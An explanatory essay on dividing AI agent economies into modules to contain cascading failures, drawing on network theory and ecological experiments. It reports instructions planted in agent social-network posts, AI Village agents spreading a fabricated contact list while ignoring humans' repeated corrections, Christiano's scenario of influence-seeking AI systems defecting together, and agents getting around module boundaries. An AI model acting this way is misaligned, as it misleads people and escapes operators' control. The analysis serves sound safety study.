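# Modular structure and cascading failures in economies of AI agents: containment against lost performance

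## AI agent economies, modules and the ways a failure spreads

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as buying goods, writing code or instructing other agents, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent economy is a set of markets, services and workflows in which such agents deal mainly with one another. The agents depend on each other much as firms, power stations or species do, so the failure of one can bring down others. One way to limit the damage is to divide the network into modules, which are groups of agents with many links to each other and few to other agents. The hope is that a failure stays within the module where it began.

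Dividing a network of AI agents into modules reduces exchange between agents in different modules, and it may leave a small module without the spare capacity to survive a loss that the whole network would have absorbed. Whether containing failures is worth these drawbacks depends a good deal on how the failures spread, which can happen in more than one way.

### Agent economies in 2026

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They expect a vast one to form unplanned and to be highly permeable, meaning that events inside it can easily affect the outside economy and vice versa.

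The parts of an AI agent economy that exist so far are modest, and most still have a person on one side. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes several that are in commercial use. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with its suppliers' human negotiators within fixed limits. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for DHL, Ryder and Flexport, mostly with human carriers. Online pricing is more automated. Large retailers run systems from vendors such as Revionics that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, and where the competitors run such systems too, no person takes part in the exchange. Since January 2026, Mastercard has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, and the merchant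 and the banks can see that an agent made the transaction.

Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several of its business functions. This early stage is a good time to choose a structure. The researchers argue that shared safeguards are easier to put together while the connections are forming, and may be impossible to add once large populations of agents are running.

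A company that deploys agents controls every link among its own. A platform operator sets the message formats, permitted channels and conditions for halting trading for agents from many companies. No operator's control extends across platforms, so none can single-handedly stop a failure that is moving through several of them, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried to interrupt one. Regulators and standards bodies are the obvious candidates to fill that gap, though Reid and colleagues only identify it and make no policy recommendations.

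Building better agents would help, but it may not be enough if the network is left alone. The same group had already argued in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) that a collection of safe agents can still be unsafe, because some failures arise only when agents interact. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) adds a point about incentives. In its parable, ninety fishing boats obey a warning about whales and go home empty, while ten ignore it and return with a catch. If the environment rewards the ten, the good conduct of the ninety may not last. Both arguments support work on the environment that agents share, but neither shows that this work should take the form of modules.

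### Nodes, links and a number for modularity

A map of an agent economy has a node for each agent and a link for each channel through which one agent can affect another. Reid and colleagues define links broadly, to include structured calls from one program to another, messages in ordinary language, and files that one agent writes and another reads. Every link also needs a substrate, their term for a shared medium such as a network, a protocol or a marketplace.

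A module is a cluster on this map. Newman, in *Detecting community structure in networks*, describes such clusters as groups of nodes with dense connections inside and sparser connections between. A link that joins two modules is a bridge link. Since almost any network has some clusters by accident, it helps to have a number for how far a given division beats chance, and the usual one is modularity, written Q:

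Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

The sum runs over the modules. For module i, eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all links that join two agents inside it, and aᵢ is the fraction of all link ends, two per link, that belong to its agents. If the ends were paired at random, a fraction aᵢ² of the links would fall inside module i, so the formula subtracts aᵢ².

Take ten agents in two groups of five. Within each group every agent has a link to every other, which makes 10 inner links per group, and 2 bridge links run between the groups. There are 22 links in all and 44 link ends. Each group holds 20 ends from its inner links and 2 from the bridges, which is 22 of 44, so a = 0.5 and a² = 0.25. The fraction of links inside each group is 10/22, or about 0.45. Therefore

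Q = 2 × (10/22 − 0.25) = 0.41

With no bridges, Q would be 0.5, the most that two equal modules can reach. It drops to 0.17 with 10 bridges and to zero with 20, because the division is then no better than chance. In practice, the groups aren't known in advance, so an analyst searches possible divisions for the one with the highest Q. Newman calls this approach robust in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*.

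Q is useful but easy to over-trust. In this simple form it counts links and ignores what they carry, so a bridge that passes one message a week counts as much as one that passes every payment. Q also depends on which dependencies the mapmaker includes. If all ten agents use one public registry of software tools, adding it to the map as an eleventh node with ten links and assigning it to one of the two modules lowers Q from 0.41 to 0.27, even though the agents already depended on it.

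### What makes the next agent fail

Reid and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into four families:

- Miscoordination: agents that are meant to cooperate act on different understandings of the task.
- Propagation and contagion: an error, a false belief, private data or a malicious instruction travels along the links.
- Strategic and incentive failures: each agent pursues its own principal's goal and the joint result is bad, as when pricing agents settle on high prices or a group exhausts a resource it shares.
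- Infrastructure and environment failures: the combined action of many agents disturbs the market or system they all act on.

This scheme works well for assigning responsibility, which was its purpose, since its makers go on to ask who can apply a control to each failure. It is less directly useful for choosing a structure. That choice depends on why agent B failed after agent A did, and the four families do not correspond to the possible reasons. B may have received a bad message, been overloaded by work that A dropped, or run out of something that A supplied. It is also possible that both agents had the same flaw and A's failure played no part in B's.

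This section mostly sets aside miscoordination, although it is common. One study that Reid and colleagues cite attributed roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to it. A muddled handover can start a cascade, but by itself it is a local fault, and a module boundary does little to prevent it. A boundary may even make miscoordination worse. When the agents on either side come from different organisations, they can interpret a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" differently, and the less the two groups interact, the fewer chances anyone has to discover the mismatch.

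### Contagion

In contagion, something harmful passes along a link and the receiving agent adopts it. Sometimes it is an attack. Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents, and Reid and colleagues report an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts there. One actor accounted for 60 duplicates. The figure does not measure how many agents obeyed.

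Contagion can also occur without an attacker. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a group chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 referred in mid-2025 to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and from then on every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

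Errors of this sort rarely disappear on their own. Reid and colleagues also cite a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flaw in the initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes they received.

When a failure spreads by contagion, each agent fails after contact with one that has already failed, so the order of failures follows the links between agents. The same content also appears in all of them, such as a planted instruction or the name of a file that doesn't exist. Operators can trace this path if they tag every piece of data with its origin and keep the tag attached at each handover. An instruction is harder to trace if its wording changes as it spreads, much as some computer viruses change their code.

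A module boundary helps against contagion because bad content must cross a bridge link, where the operator can put a check. The check might be a filter, a step that paraphrases each message, or an agent that reads outside material but has no permission to act on it. But contagion has to get across only once. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 malicious posts, each independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 506 posts gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁶, which is more than 99 per cent. Fewer bridges and better checks mostly delay the spread, which is useful only if a person or a monitoring system uses the time. The boundary must also cover shared files. The false belief in the AI Village spread through stored files as well as chat, and a rule about who may message whom would not have covered the files.

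### Overload

Overload needs no bad content. One agent stops, its work goes to others, and the extra work makes them fail in turn.

Dividing agents into modules can make a failure worse. For example, six freight-booking agents might each handle 80 bookings an hour and have capacity for 100. If one stops and the other five share its work, each handles 96 an hour, which is within capacity. But if the six are split into two modules of three that cannot pass work to each other, losing one agent leaves the other two in its module with 120 bookings an hour each. Both then fail, and half the system is lost.

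If two of the six agents stop at once, each remaining agent in the undivided group faces 120 bookings, and the whole group collapses. In the divided group, three agents survive if both losses are in the same module, which is true of 6 of the 15 possible pairs. Otherwise, that group also collapses completely. The boundary therefore does harm when one agent stops but sometimes helps when two do.

The remedy is a reserve, spare capacity that lets a module run alone. A module of three agents can cover for the loss of one only if each agent normally runs at no more than two-thirds of its limit. If each agent handles 60 bookings an hour, the small modules are safe against any single loss, but the system handles 360 bookings an hour instead of 480.

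Reid and colleagues describe a cascade in a market where many consumers' agents shop for energy or insurance. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it together. The surge in demand makes that seller raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, where demand then surges. They also give a more mundane example, which seems more likely to happen day to day. A team of agents shares a daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service and uses it up well before the reset, so every agent stalls, including those that used little.

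When overload spreads failure, the logs show queues and response times climbing before each agent fails. The next agent to fail is whichever one took over the failed agent's work, even if the two never exchanged a message. The gaps between failures tend to shorten because fewer agents carry the same total load. Overloaded agents work again once the load is removed, but removing the load doesn't fix an agent with a false belief in its memory.

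### Missing input

An agent can also fail because something it needs stops arriving. For example, a server run by volunteers might supply market data to agents at dozens of companies. The volunteers don't know which agents connect to it, and the companies have no dealings with one another. If the server goes down, every agent without a second feed stops, and then the agents waiting for their results stop too.

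These failures spread downstream from the supplier. Each agent keeps running for about as long as its stored inputs last, so the sequence can be slow and uneven. Agents with an alternative supplier keep working while those around them fail, which is a strong clue that the cause is lost supply. The logs contain many waits and time-outs but few wrong answers.

That pattern holds for machines that stop when they lack a part, but agents built on language models don't reliably stop. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel request that reaches a booking agent without a departure airport or a class of travel. The agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, and in this case books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request has to arrive as a form with fixed fields, the agent finds the empty fields, stops and asks for the missing details. A steel shortage stops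 a car factory, but an agent missing a fact may invent one and pass it along, which turns missing input into contagion. Forms with required fields prevent this but cause more stoppages. This difference between factories and agents matters when applying supply-chain research to agent economies.

A module boundary helps only if the module has its own supplier or a stock to draw on, so that it can keep working through a failure elsewhere. Without either, the boundary is useless, and closing it in an emergency makes things worse by cutting off every agent whose supplier is on the other side.

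### Common cause

Sometimes many agents fail together without anything passing between them, because they share a flaw or the same shock hits each of them separately. If a thousand purchasing agents run on one language model that misreads a new invoice format, all thousand will misread it. If the provider ships a faulty update, they may all fail on the same morning.

The Gradient Institute's two reports classify reliance on a single model differently. In 2025, Reid and colleagues listed "monoculture collapse" as one of six ways a multi-agent system can fail. The 2026 report instead treats reliance on one model as a risk factor that makes other failures, such as false consensus, more likely. Both classifications are defensible, but the earlier one is safer for decisions about structure. Barriers against contagion do not prevent failures caused by a shared model, and the term "risk factor"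 can suggest that they do. Two modules with no bridge links, and the maximum Q of 0.5 for two modules, will still fail together if they run on the same flawed model. Using a different model in each module gives less protection than it seems to, since models from separate developers make many of the same mistakes.

The sign of a shared flaw is that the failed agents have a model version, provider or data feed in common, while their failures show no pattern by module or position in the network. The agents fail at the same moment, or each fails when it first receives the input that triggers the flaw.

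### Reading the trace

On paper, then, a decent log should settle which of these has happened. In practice there are several traps.

Agents can exchange messages far faster than people can follow, so contagion across a hundred agents may look simultaneous in a log that records only minutes. To show the order of events, logs need timestamps from synchronized clocks, with a resolution finer than the time between messages. A common cause can just as easily look like contagion, because agents that check a price feed at different times will respond to one bad price at different times.

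A company tends to buy one model and link its own agents closely, so agents in the same module often run the same model. When that module fails and its neighbours don't, the cause could be either contagion or a flaw the agents share. A failure in an agent with the same model but no link to the group suggests a common cause, while a failure in a closely linked agent with a different model suggests contagion. By that test, the phantom list in the AI Village was contagion, because agents from different developers took up the belief.

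Mixed cases are probably common. The shopping agents above, for example, respond to a shared signal (a common cause) and then swamp a seller (overload). A boundary might contain the damage from that surge without preventing another surge.

All of this requires logs that usually nobody has when a failure crosses organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that each company's records end at its own boundary and aren't linked to its neighbours' by default. They also note that sometimes no single step was decisive, because many reasonable actions added up to the harm. Real data on agent failures are scarce too, since public databases record the dramatic incidents and companies have reasons to keep the rest private. Nobody can yet say what share of agent failures spreads by contagion and what share has a common cause, though the value of modules depends on that ratio more than on almost anything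 else.

### The failure that nobody recovers from

For a single company, the stakes are lost bookings and a bad week. Concern about failures on a larger scale predates the agent economy. In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how a society that has handed much of its work to AI systems might reach a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". In his account, roughly, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a local shock, and a few automated systems respond badly and enlarge the disturbance. Other systems then face conditions increasingly unlike those of their training and begin to fail as well, while frightened people make things worse.

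The failure up to this point is a cascade, which has some small precedents. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly cut the value of US shares by about a trillion dollars. Tomašev and colleagues treat the crash as a warning of what a permeable agent economy could do to the human one. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which an error in an AI-run electricity grid blacks out a country. Neither case is evidence that an unrecoverable failure is likely, because share prices recovered in 2010 and the blackout is hypothetical.

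In Christiano's version, some of the AI systems have also come to seek influence for its own sake, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes to contain failures with modules. These systems behave well as long as doing so benefits them. When a crisis changes that, they stop, and they can all stop at about the same time without communicating, because their failures have a common cause. Modules might slow the first part of the story, where each failure disturbs the conditions for the next system, but they would do little about systems that each reach the same conclusion separately.

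In the essay, Christiano also says that society might not find the will to respond until it has seen a clear, medium-sized failure, and that it might never see one if people get good at stopping small failures early. Modules are a way to stop them early. This is a reason to record and publish the failures that module boundaries contain, though it doesn't seem a sufficient reason to let failures spread on purpose.

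Christiano offered the scenario as a story and conceded that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". Many people dispute its assumption about influence-seeking systems, but the cascade part doesn't depend on that assumption. It requires only wide dependence on brittle systems and a large enough shock.

### The trade-off

In the same essay, Christiano saw no way for unaided humans to withstand such a failure without a large effort to reduce their dependence on machines, which he thought might be very expensive. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that the expense could be greater still. If AI systems can coordinate more cheaply than people can, an economy gains more from joining them together, and a country that keeps its AI-run companies apart for safety may fall behind one that lets them merge.

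A rough inequality shows what has to be weighed. Let c be the share of ordinary output that division costs, every day, in lost exchange and idle reserves. Let p be the chance, on any given day, of a failure that could spread. Let D be the damage from such a failure in the undivided network and d the damage in the divided one, both in days of output. Division pays if

c < p × (D − d)

If such a failure happens about once every thousand days, and loses 30 days of output without modules but 10 with them, the right-hand side is 0.02. A division into modules is then worthwhile if it reduces output by 1 per cent, but not if it reduces output by 3 per cent.

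The terms of the inequality depend on the kind of failure. For a failure with a common cause, D and d are nearly equal, so modules bring almost no benefit but still reduce performance. For overload, d can exceed D, as it did when one of the six booking agents stopped. If nobody recovers from a failure, D can't sensibly be measured in days of output, and a small reduction in the failure's probability could justify a large c. Nobody has measured p, D or d for agent economies. The best measurements available come from networks with a much longer history of failures, such as food webs, supply chains and power grids, and they apply to AI agents only where failures spread in the same way.

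## Deciding whether to divide the network: evidence from ecology

Ecologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether modules make a network of species safer. They have drawn on a well-known formula, many simulations and, more recently, experiments in which researchers built networks of living things and then damaged them. The evidence suggests that modules limit the spread of a large local loss. They do much less to stabilize a network against small disturbances, and they can harm species that depend on one another's help.

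### May's stability condition

Lecture slides by the Bascompte Lab, *food webs*, take the dispute back to 1955, when Robert MacArthur argued that a community should become more stable as its food web gains links. If one species does badly, energy then has other paths to follow. In 1972 Robert May showed that in a large network with random links, the opposite is true. In the form that Allesina and Tang (2012) use in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, his condition for stability is

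σ√(SC) < d

"Stable" has a narrow meaning here: after a tiny disturbance, every population returns to its previous level. The terms are as follows:

- S is the number of species.
- C, the connectance, is the probability that any two species affect each other. SC is therefore roughly the number of partners that each species has.
- σ is the typical strength of an effect. In May's model the effects are random and average zero, so some help and some harm, and σ is their standard deviation.
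- d is self-regulation, the speed at which a population would return to its normal level if no other species changed. A crowded species might run out of nesting sites, for example.

The left side is the combined push a species gets from its partners. Random pushes partly cancel, so the combined push grows with the square root of SC, and four times as many partners push only twice as hard. The right side is the pull that returns the species to normal.

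The proof uses a matrix of the effects of each species on every other, with −d on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or die away. In a large random network, the eigenvalues fill a circle of radius σ√(SC) centred on −d. If the whole circle lies to the left of zero, every disturbance dies away. The change at the threshold is abrupt, with nearly every random network stable just below it and almost none stable just above it.

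May also suggested that model communities would "do better if the interactions tend to be arranged in blocks", which is roughly the argument for modules.

### Fewer links or better-placed links

Suppose that σ = 0.3 and d = 1, and compare four ways of linking 200 species.

| Network | Partners per species | σ√(SC) | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species together, C = 0.1 | 20 | 1.34 | No |
| Two separate blocks of 100, C = 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | Yes |
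| Two separate blocks of 100, C = 0.2 | 20 | 1.34 | No |
| 200 species together, C = 0.05 | 10 | 0.95 | Yes |

The gain in stability came from removing links, and dividing the network into two blocks added nothing. The split also removed half of each species' partners, and the benefit disappears when the blocks are kept but those partners are restored (third row). Removing half the links at random, without any blocks, stabilises the network just as well (last row).

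An operator could also stabilise the original network without removing links, either by raising d to 1.4 or by weakening the links until σ is 0.22. For AI agents, a higher d might mean spending caps or regular resets to a known state, and a lower σ might mean that no agent acts on just one message from another. These measures have drawbacks too, but an operator should compare them with division before cutting any links.

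May's own illustration appears to contradict the table. He compared communities of 12 species in which 15 per cent of pairs interact with communities divided into three separate blocks of four, where 45 per cent of the pairs within each block interact. Species in both have about the same number of partners, yet the undivided communities were essentially never stable and the divided ones were stable 35 per cent of the time. The likely explanation is that the threshold is sharp only in large networks, and a block of four can easily be stable by chance.

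The same illustration shows a limitation of May's condition, which counts the whole community as unstable when any one block is. If three independent blocks are all stable at once 35 per cent of the time, each one is stable about 70 per cent of the time, since 0.7³ is about 0.35. When only one block is unstable, the other two would carry on as normal, which matters a great deal to someone who wants modules to contain failures.

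### Moving links without removing any

Isolating the effect of how links are arranged requires holding the number of links fixed. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, did this for communities of 1,000 species in two blocks, with one pair of species in five interacting. They shifted the links in steps, from all running between the blocks to all running within them. At each step they generated 50 communities and compared them with 50 unstructured ones on the amount of self-regulation a community needs to be stable.

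Whether modules help depends on the average effect that one species has on another. With two equal blocks, modules made no difference when the average was zero or positive (more help than harm), and helped moderately when it was negative. For the settings in the simulations, the paper's formulas imply that separating the blocks completely reduces the necessary self-regulation by about a tenth if the effects that two linked species have on each other are unrelated in strength.

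When links do harm on average, the choice of which pairs are linked adds randomness beyond the variation in link strength. Packing the same links into two denser blocks reduces this extra randomness a little. When links help on average, the community has a bigger problem, because all its populations can rise or fall together, each reinforcing the change in the others. Splitting the community into equal halves leaves each species with as many partners as before, so both halves have the same problem.

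Unequal blocks are worse. Suppose the 1,000 species, each with 200 partners, are divided into blocks of 750 and 250, and all the links move inside the blocks. If the links are equally dense in both, each species in the large block has 240 partners and each in the small block has 80. The total number of links is unchanged, but the large block is more densely linked than the original community, and the whole community is only as stable as its least stable block. It therefore needs about 10 per cent more self-regulation than it did undivided if the effects average zero, and about 20 per cent more if they are strongly positive. When the average is negative, unequal sizes shrink the benefit of modules and can reverse it.

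An agent economy would probably have unequal modules, with one dominant marketplace and a few small ones rather than two halves. A rule that pushes the same amount of trade inside each marketplace could make the dominant one less stable than the whole economy was before the rule.

Grilli and colleagues then made the model more realistic by giving each species a size and letting it eat only smaller ones. The benefit of modules nearly vanished. They concluded that no structure is stabilising in itself, and that a map of who interacts with whom can't show whether a network is stable without estimates of the strengths and signs of the interactions. For the same reason, a high Q on a map of agents isn't enough to show that their network is stable.

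### Links that dampen and links that reinforce

The sign of the links has a much larger effect than their arrangement. If rabbits become more numerous, foxes have more food and multiply, and the extra foxes bring rabbit numbers back down, so the link dampens the deviation. If bees become more numerous, flowers set more seed, and the extra flowers feed more bees, so this link reinforces the deviation. Competition also reinforces deviations, because when one competitor declines, the other gains ground and pushes it down further.

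Allesina and Tang derived a stability condition for each type of link and checked the conditions by simulation. With a tenth of all pairs interacting and self-regulation four times σ, the largest network that was stable at least half the time had 1,201 species if every link joined a predator to its prey, 168 if the links were random, 62 if every link was competitive and 41 if every link was mutually beneficial. The effects in a network of mutual help don't cancel, so their total grows in proportion to the number of partners instead of its square root.

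Weakening the links is a sensible way to steady a network of competitors or mutual helpers, but a predator–prey network can become more stable when its links grow stronger, because stronger links correct deviations more firmly. An operator who throttles every channel between agents as a precaution may therefore weaken some of these corrections.

A market shows why the signs of agents' effects on one another have to be known before deciding whether to divide the network. If buyers deal only with sellers, and sellers only with buyers, all links run between the two groups, the reverse of a modular structure. Grilli and colleagues found this structure highly destabilising when each group does net harm to the other. A rise in one group lowers the other, which allows the first to rise further. But the same structure can be stabilising when the effects average zero and tend to have opposite signs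 in the two directions, as with predators and prey.

### Returning to normal and staying alive

So far, "stable" has meant that a network returns to its previous state after a small disturbance. An operator who fears a cascade is more likely to ask how many agents would still be working afterwards. Ecologists measure the equivalent as persistence, the share of species that survive.

If a community of fifty species loses two and then stabilises, it has not returned to its original state, but its persistence is 96 per cent. Another community might recover from every small disturbance and still collapse when one important species dies out, and an analysis of small disturbances would not reveal that risk.

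The evidence on persistence favours modules. In *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence*, Stouffer and Bascompte (2011) found that food webs with compartments (modules) kept more of their species over the long term. The compartments impeded the spread of extinctions and contributed more to persistence in more complex webs. The Bascompte Lab's slides present the paper alongside a model that tracks how each species' total mass changes as its members grow, breathe, eat and are eaten. In this type of model, species can starve when their prey disappears. May's equations describe only what happens near the balance point and cannot follow a community through a series of extinctions.

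This finding doesn't really contradict the one by Grilli and colleagues, because a module boundary can leave small oscillations almost unchanged and still stop an extinction from causing more extinctions in other modules.

Thébault and Fontaine (2010), in *Stability of Ecological Communities and the Architecture of Mutualistic and Trophic Networks*, measured both persistence and resilience in about 7,200 simulated networks of plants and animals. In some networks, the animals harmed the plants by feeding on them. In others, the plants and animals helped each other, as flowers and pollinators do. Modularity raised resilience (the speed of return after a disturbance) in the feeding networks and lowered persistence in the mutually beneficial ones.

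In the second result, more links improved survival in the mutually beneficial networks mainly because better-connected networks were less modular. This accounted for 0.43 of the total standardised effect of 0.47. A flower that shares pollinators with many other flowers benefits when those flowers feed the pollinators. But plants that share harmful insects are worse off, because a plant that feeds more of the insects increases the harm to its neighbours.

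The gain in resilience is harder to reconcile with the tiny effect that Grilli and colleagues found in their food webs. The two studies used networks of different shapes. Thébault and Fontaine's networks had also generally lost some species before reaching equilibrium, whereas Grilli and colleagues assumed an equilibrium with all species present. Perhaps modules are more useful in networks that have already lost their most fragile parts, but neither paper settles the question.

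Thébault and Fontaine also compared their predictions with 34 real pollination networks and 23 real networks of plants and plant-eating insects. The feeding networks were more modular, as predicted. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for how many partners each species had, so part of the pattern might reflect sparser links, the same problem as in the table of 200 species.

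### Boundaries that stay partly open

Most real boundaries let something through. Mougi (2018), in *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability*, modelled two food webs in separate habitats with a shared zone between them. He varied the share of species that could travel and how readily they moved. He generated 1,000 webs for each setting and counted how many recovered from a small disturbance.

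Webs with fewer travelling species were more stable when animals moved only rarely, but less stable when they moved readily. A limited connection can therefore be worse than either no connection or an extensive one. Webs of 200 species were stable only at intermediate rates of movement, and within that range they did better with more travelling species. They also did better if travelling species could continue into the far habitat rather than having to stop in the shared zone.

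Mougi's explanation is that migration adds to self-regulation. Animals move from places where they are numerous to places where they are few, which evens out local booms and busts. Agents that pass excess work to another module have a similar effect, at least while agents there have spare capacity.

The travellers in the model carry nothing harmful, which is an important omission for anyone worried about contagion. The model also covers small disturbances rather than extinctions. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that each link removed between modules makes the system a little safer, which matters when deciding how many of those links to leave.

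### Springtails in a network of patches

Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) were the first to test the containment theory on living populations, in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact*. They used springtails, tiny wingless animals that live in soil, and kept them in patches connected by corridors. They depleted the population of one patch and measured what happened to the others.

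In highly modular networks, the damage stayed inside the module where it began. Patches outside that module might have done better merely because they were farther from the damage. *Networks on the workbench*, an earlier conference abstract on the work (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), therefore compares patches the same number of steps from the damage. The team used image recognition to track the hundreds of animals in a network. Patches inside the damaged module had fewer animals than those outside it, so distance alone could not explain the protection.

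The patches next to the depleted one presumably lost animals that moved into it and received few in return. Nothing contagious spread from it, so the closest equivalent among the agent failures described earlier is missing input. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the loss of a supplier than about a malicious instruction.

The team's simulations showed the trade-off between containment and lost performance in its simplest form. More modular networks supported a smaller total population when there was no disturbance, but a larger one when there was. In *The Importance of Being Modular*, a commentary on the experiment, Sales-Pardo (2017) notes that modular networks held more animals even when the disturbance was strong.

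The evidence for that loss is limited, because it comes from the model and not from counts of animals. The 2014 abstract reported no trend in the number of animals across networks of the same size but different modularity, while the protection did grow with modularity. The loss may have been too small to detect, or there may have been too little early data. Either way, the springtail data don't give a value for c, the share of ordinary output lost to division, or show how often a disturbance must occur before the protection is worth having.

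Two later experiments with the same species complicate this finding. The first, *Corridor quality buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* (2023), used 3D-printed arenas with four patches in a square, joined by four corridors. Good corridors helped populations get through droughts, so the links that let damage out of a patch can also bring help in, and a boundary around a module blocks both.

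The other, *Spread of networked populations is determined by the interplay between dispersal behavior* (2023), compared regular grids of patches with networks in which some or all of the links had been rewired at random. How fast springtails spread depended on a number called algebraic connectivity, which is low when cutting a few links would nearly split the network in two. This number predicted spread in both the model and the real networks. An operator might find it useful alongside Q because it is sensitive to bottlenecks, though it too describes only the links on the map.

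### Seaweed on a rocky shore

Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) tested the theory outside the laboratory in *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*. On Mediterranean shores, a tall seaweed forms a canopy. When the canopy is damaged, a low mat of algae called turf can replace it. The team set up three identical networks, each with three modules of canopy plots, and joined the plots with corridors of thinned canopy through which turf could spread.

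According to a summary of the study, fmread's *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks*, each module had five plots, 30 centimetres square, with corridors 120 centimetres long. In 2018 the researchers stripped four of the five plots in the central module of each network, and returned every summer from 2019 to 2023. Turf covered about 30 per cent of the stripped plots at first and about 70 per cent in later years.

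The turf spread mainly to the untouched plots of the damaged module and little to the other modules. This is much closer to contagion than the springtail experiment was, because turf travels along the links, establishes itself and spreads again from there. Containment also worked for five years amid waves and weather, which is encouraging.

But all three field networks were modular, so the comparison with a randomly linked network comes from a computer model, in which turf spread more widely without modules. In the field, an untouched plot in the damaged module was also close to four stripped plots, so some of the difference could be due to proximity. Mintrone and colleagues argue that their model makes such alternatives unlikely. Theory also predicts more protection farther from the damage, but according to fmread, the field data did not clearly show that pattern. The researchers attributed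 this to waves and other disturbances at the edges of the networks.

The two containment experiments are fairly good evidence that modules can confine a local loss, whether it spreads as a shortage or as an invader. But each involved only a single species or a pair of competitors in a small network. Martins, Garcia-Callejas and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *The propagation of disturbances in ecological networks* and concluded that the scale over which disturbances spread remains largely unknown.

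### From species to AI agents

Ecology's most useful lesson for agent economies is that an operator should find out whether links dampen or reinforce deviations before choosing modules. This isn't just an analogy between agents and animals, because May's condition and its successors apply to any system of differential equations near equilibrium. The lesson assumes that agents react roughly in proportion to small changes, which holds better for prices and workloads than for beliefs.

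A buying agent and a selling agent often dampen each other's changes. When the seller raises its price, the buyer orders less, and the price comes down. Agents that treat each other's statements as evidence reinforce each other's claims, as those in the AI Village did over the phantom contact list. An operator can test a link by making a small change to one agent, such as changing its price by 1 per cent, and watching whether the response reverses the change or amplifies it.

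Testing with only small disturbances can mislead, though, because a link can dampen small ones and spread large ones. When one of the freight-booking agents described earlier is slightly busier than usual for an hour, passing work around evens out the load, but when two stop completely, the same links overload the rest. A test therefore needs to include the loss of a whole agent.

A large undivided network can be quite steady if its links mostly dampen disturbances. The case for modules then rests on the risk of large losses, like those imposed in the springtail and seaweed experiments. The case is weaker where agents supply each other with things they need. Like flowers and pollinators, these agents depend on each other, and dividing them can cause the failures it was meant to prevent unless each module has its own suppliers or reserves. Links that only pass on opinions are sensible links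 to cut or check first, because an agent that stops copying its neighbours' beliefs loses some information but not its supplies.

A real agent economy will have all of these interaction types at once, often between the same two agents. Thébault and Fontaine listed combining different types in one network as an open problem for ecology, so agent designers can't take a solution from their work.

The existence of modules in robust natural systems is not good evidence for dividing an agent economy. Guimerà, Stouffer and colleagues (2010), in *Origin of compartmentalization in food webs*, found that species' niches could entirely explain the compartments in real food webs. Animals that live in similar ways eat similar things, so clusters form whether or not they protect any species. Real food webs are also what remains after a long history of extinctions, a filter that a new agent economy has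 not been through.

The comparison with ecology fails most clearly because agents can deliberately change their links, which species do not do. A purchasing agent that loses access to its cheapest supplier may find a reseller on its own side of the boundary within minutes, and that reseller then becomes an unrecorded bridge link. The agent's owner may even reward it for finding one. In the ecological experiments, boundaries stayed where the researchers put them, so the results probably overstate how well the same boundaries would work among agents with a reason to get around them.

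## Choosing how many links to leave between modules

An operator who divides a network of agents into modules must also decide how many bridge links to leave between them. The safest number depends on what the links carry. Fewer links are safer if they carry messages that can mislead the receiving agents, but if they let a busy module hand work to an idle one, removing them all makes large failures more likely. Researchers who study epidemics, power grids and banks have reached different answers to versions of this problem, largely because they made different assumptions about what passes along a link.

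### Messages

Suppose that every agent in one module has taken up a malicious instruction. The module has k bridge links, each leading to a different module that is still healthy, and t is the chance that the instruction crosses any one link and takes over the module at the far end. On average, the first module passes the failure to kt others. If those modules also have k links leading onward, they pass it to (kt)² more, and so on. As long as kt is below 1, the average number of modules hit, counting the first, is

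1 + kt + (kt)² + … = 1/(1 − kt)

With t = 0.04, 20 links give kt = 0.8, and a failure affects five modules on average. With 24 links, kt is 0.96 and the average rises to 25. With 30 links, kt is 1.2, the sum has no limit, and only the size of the network bounds the failure.

Even at kt = 1.2, about two-thirds of such failures die out by chance after reaching a few modules. Three in a row would die out nearly a third of the time, even though a fourth could reach most of the modules. An operator who has seen three failures die out therefore can't conclude that the number of links is safe.

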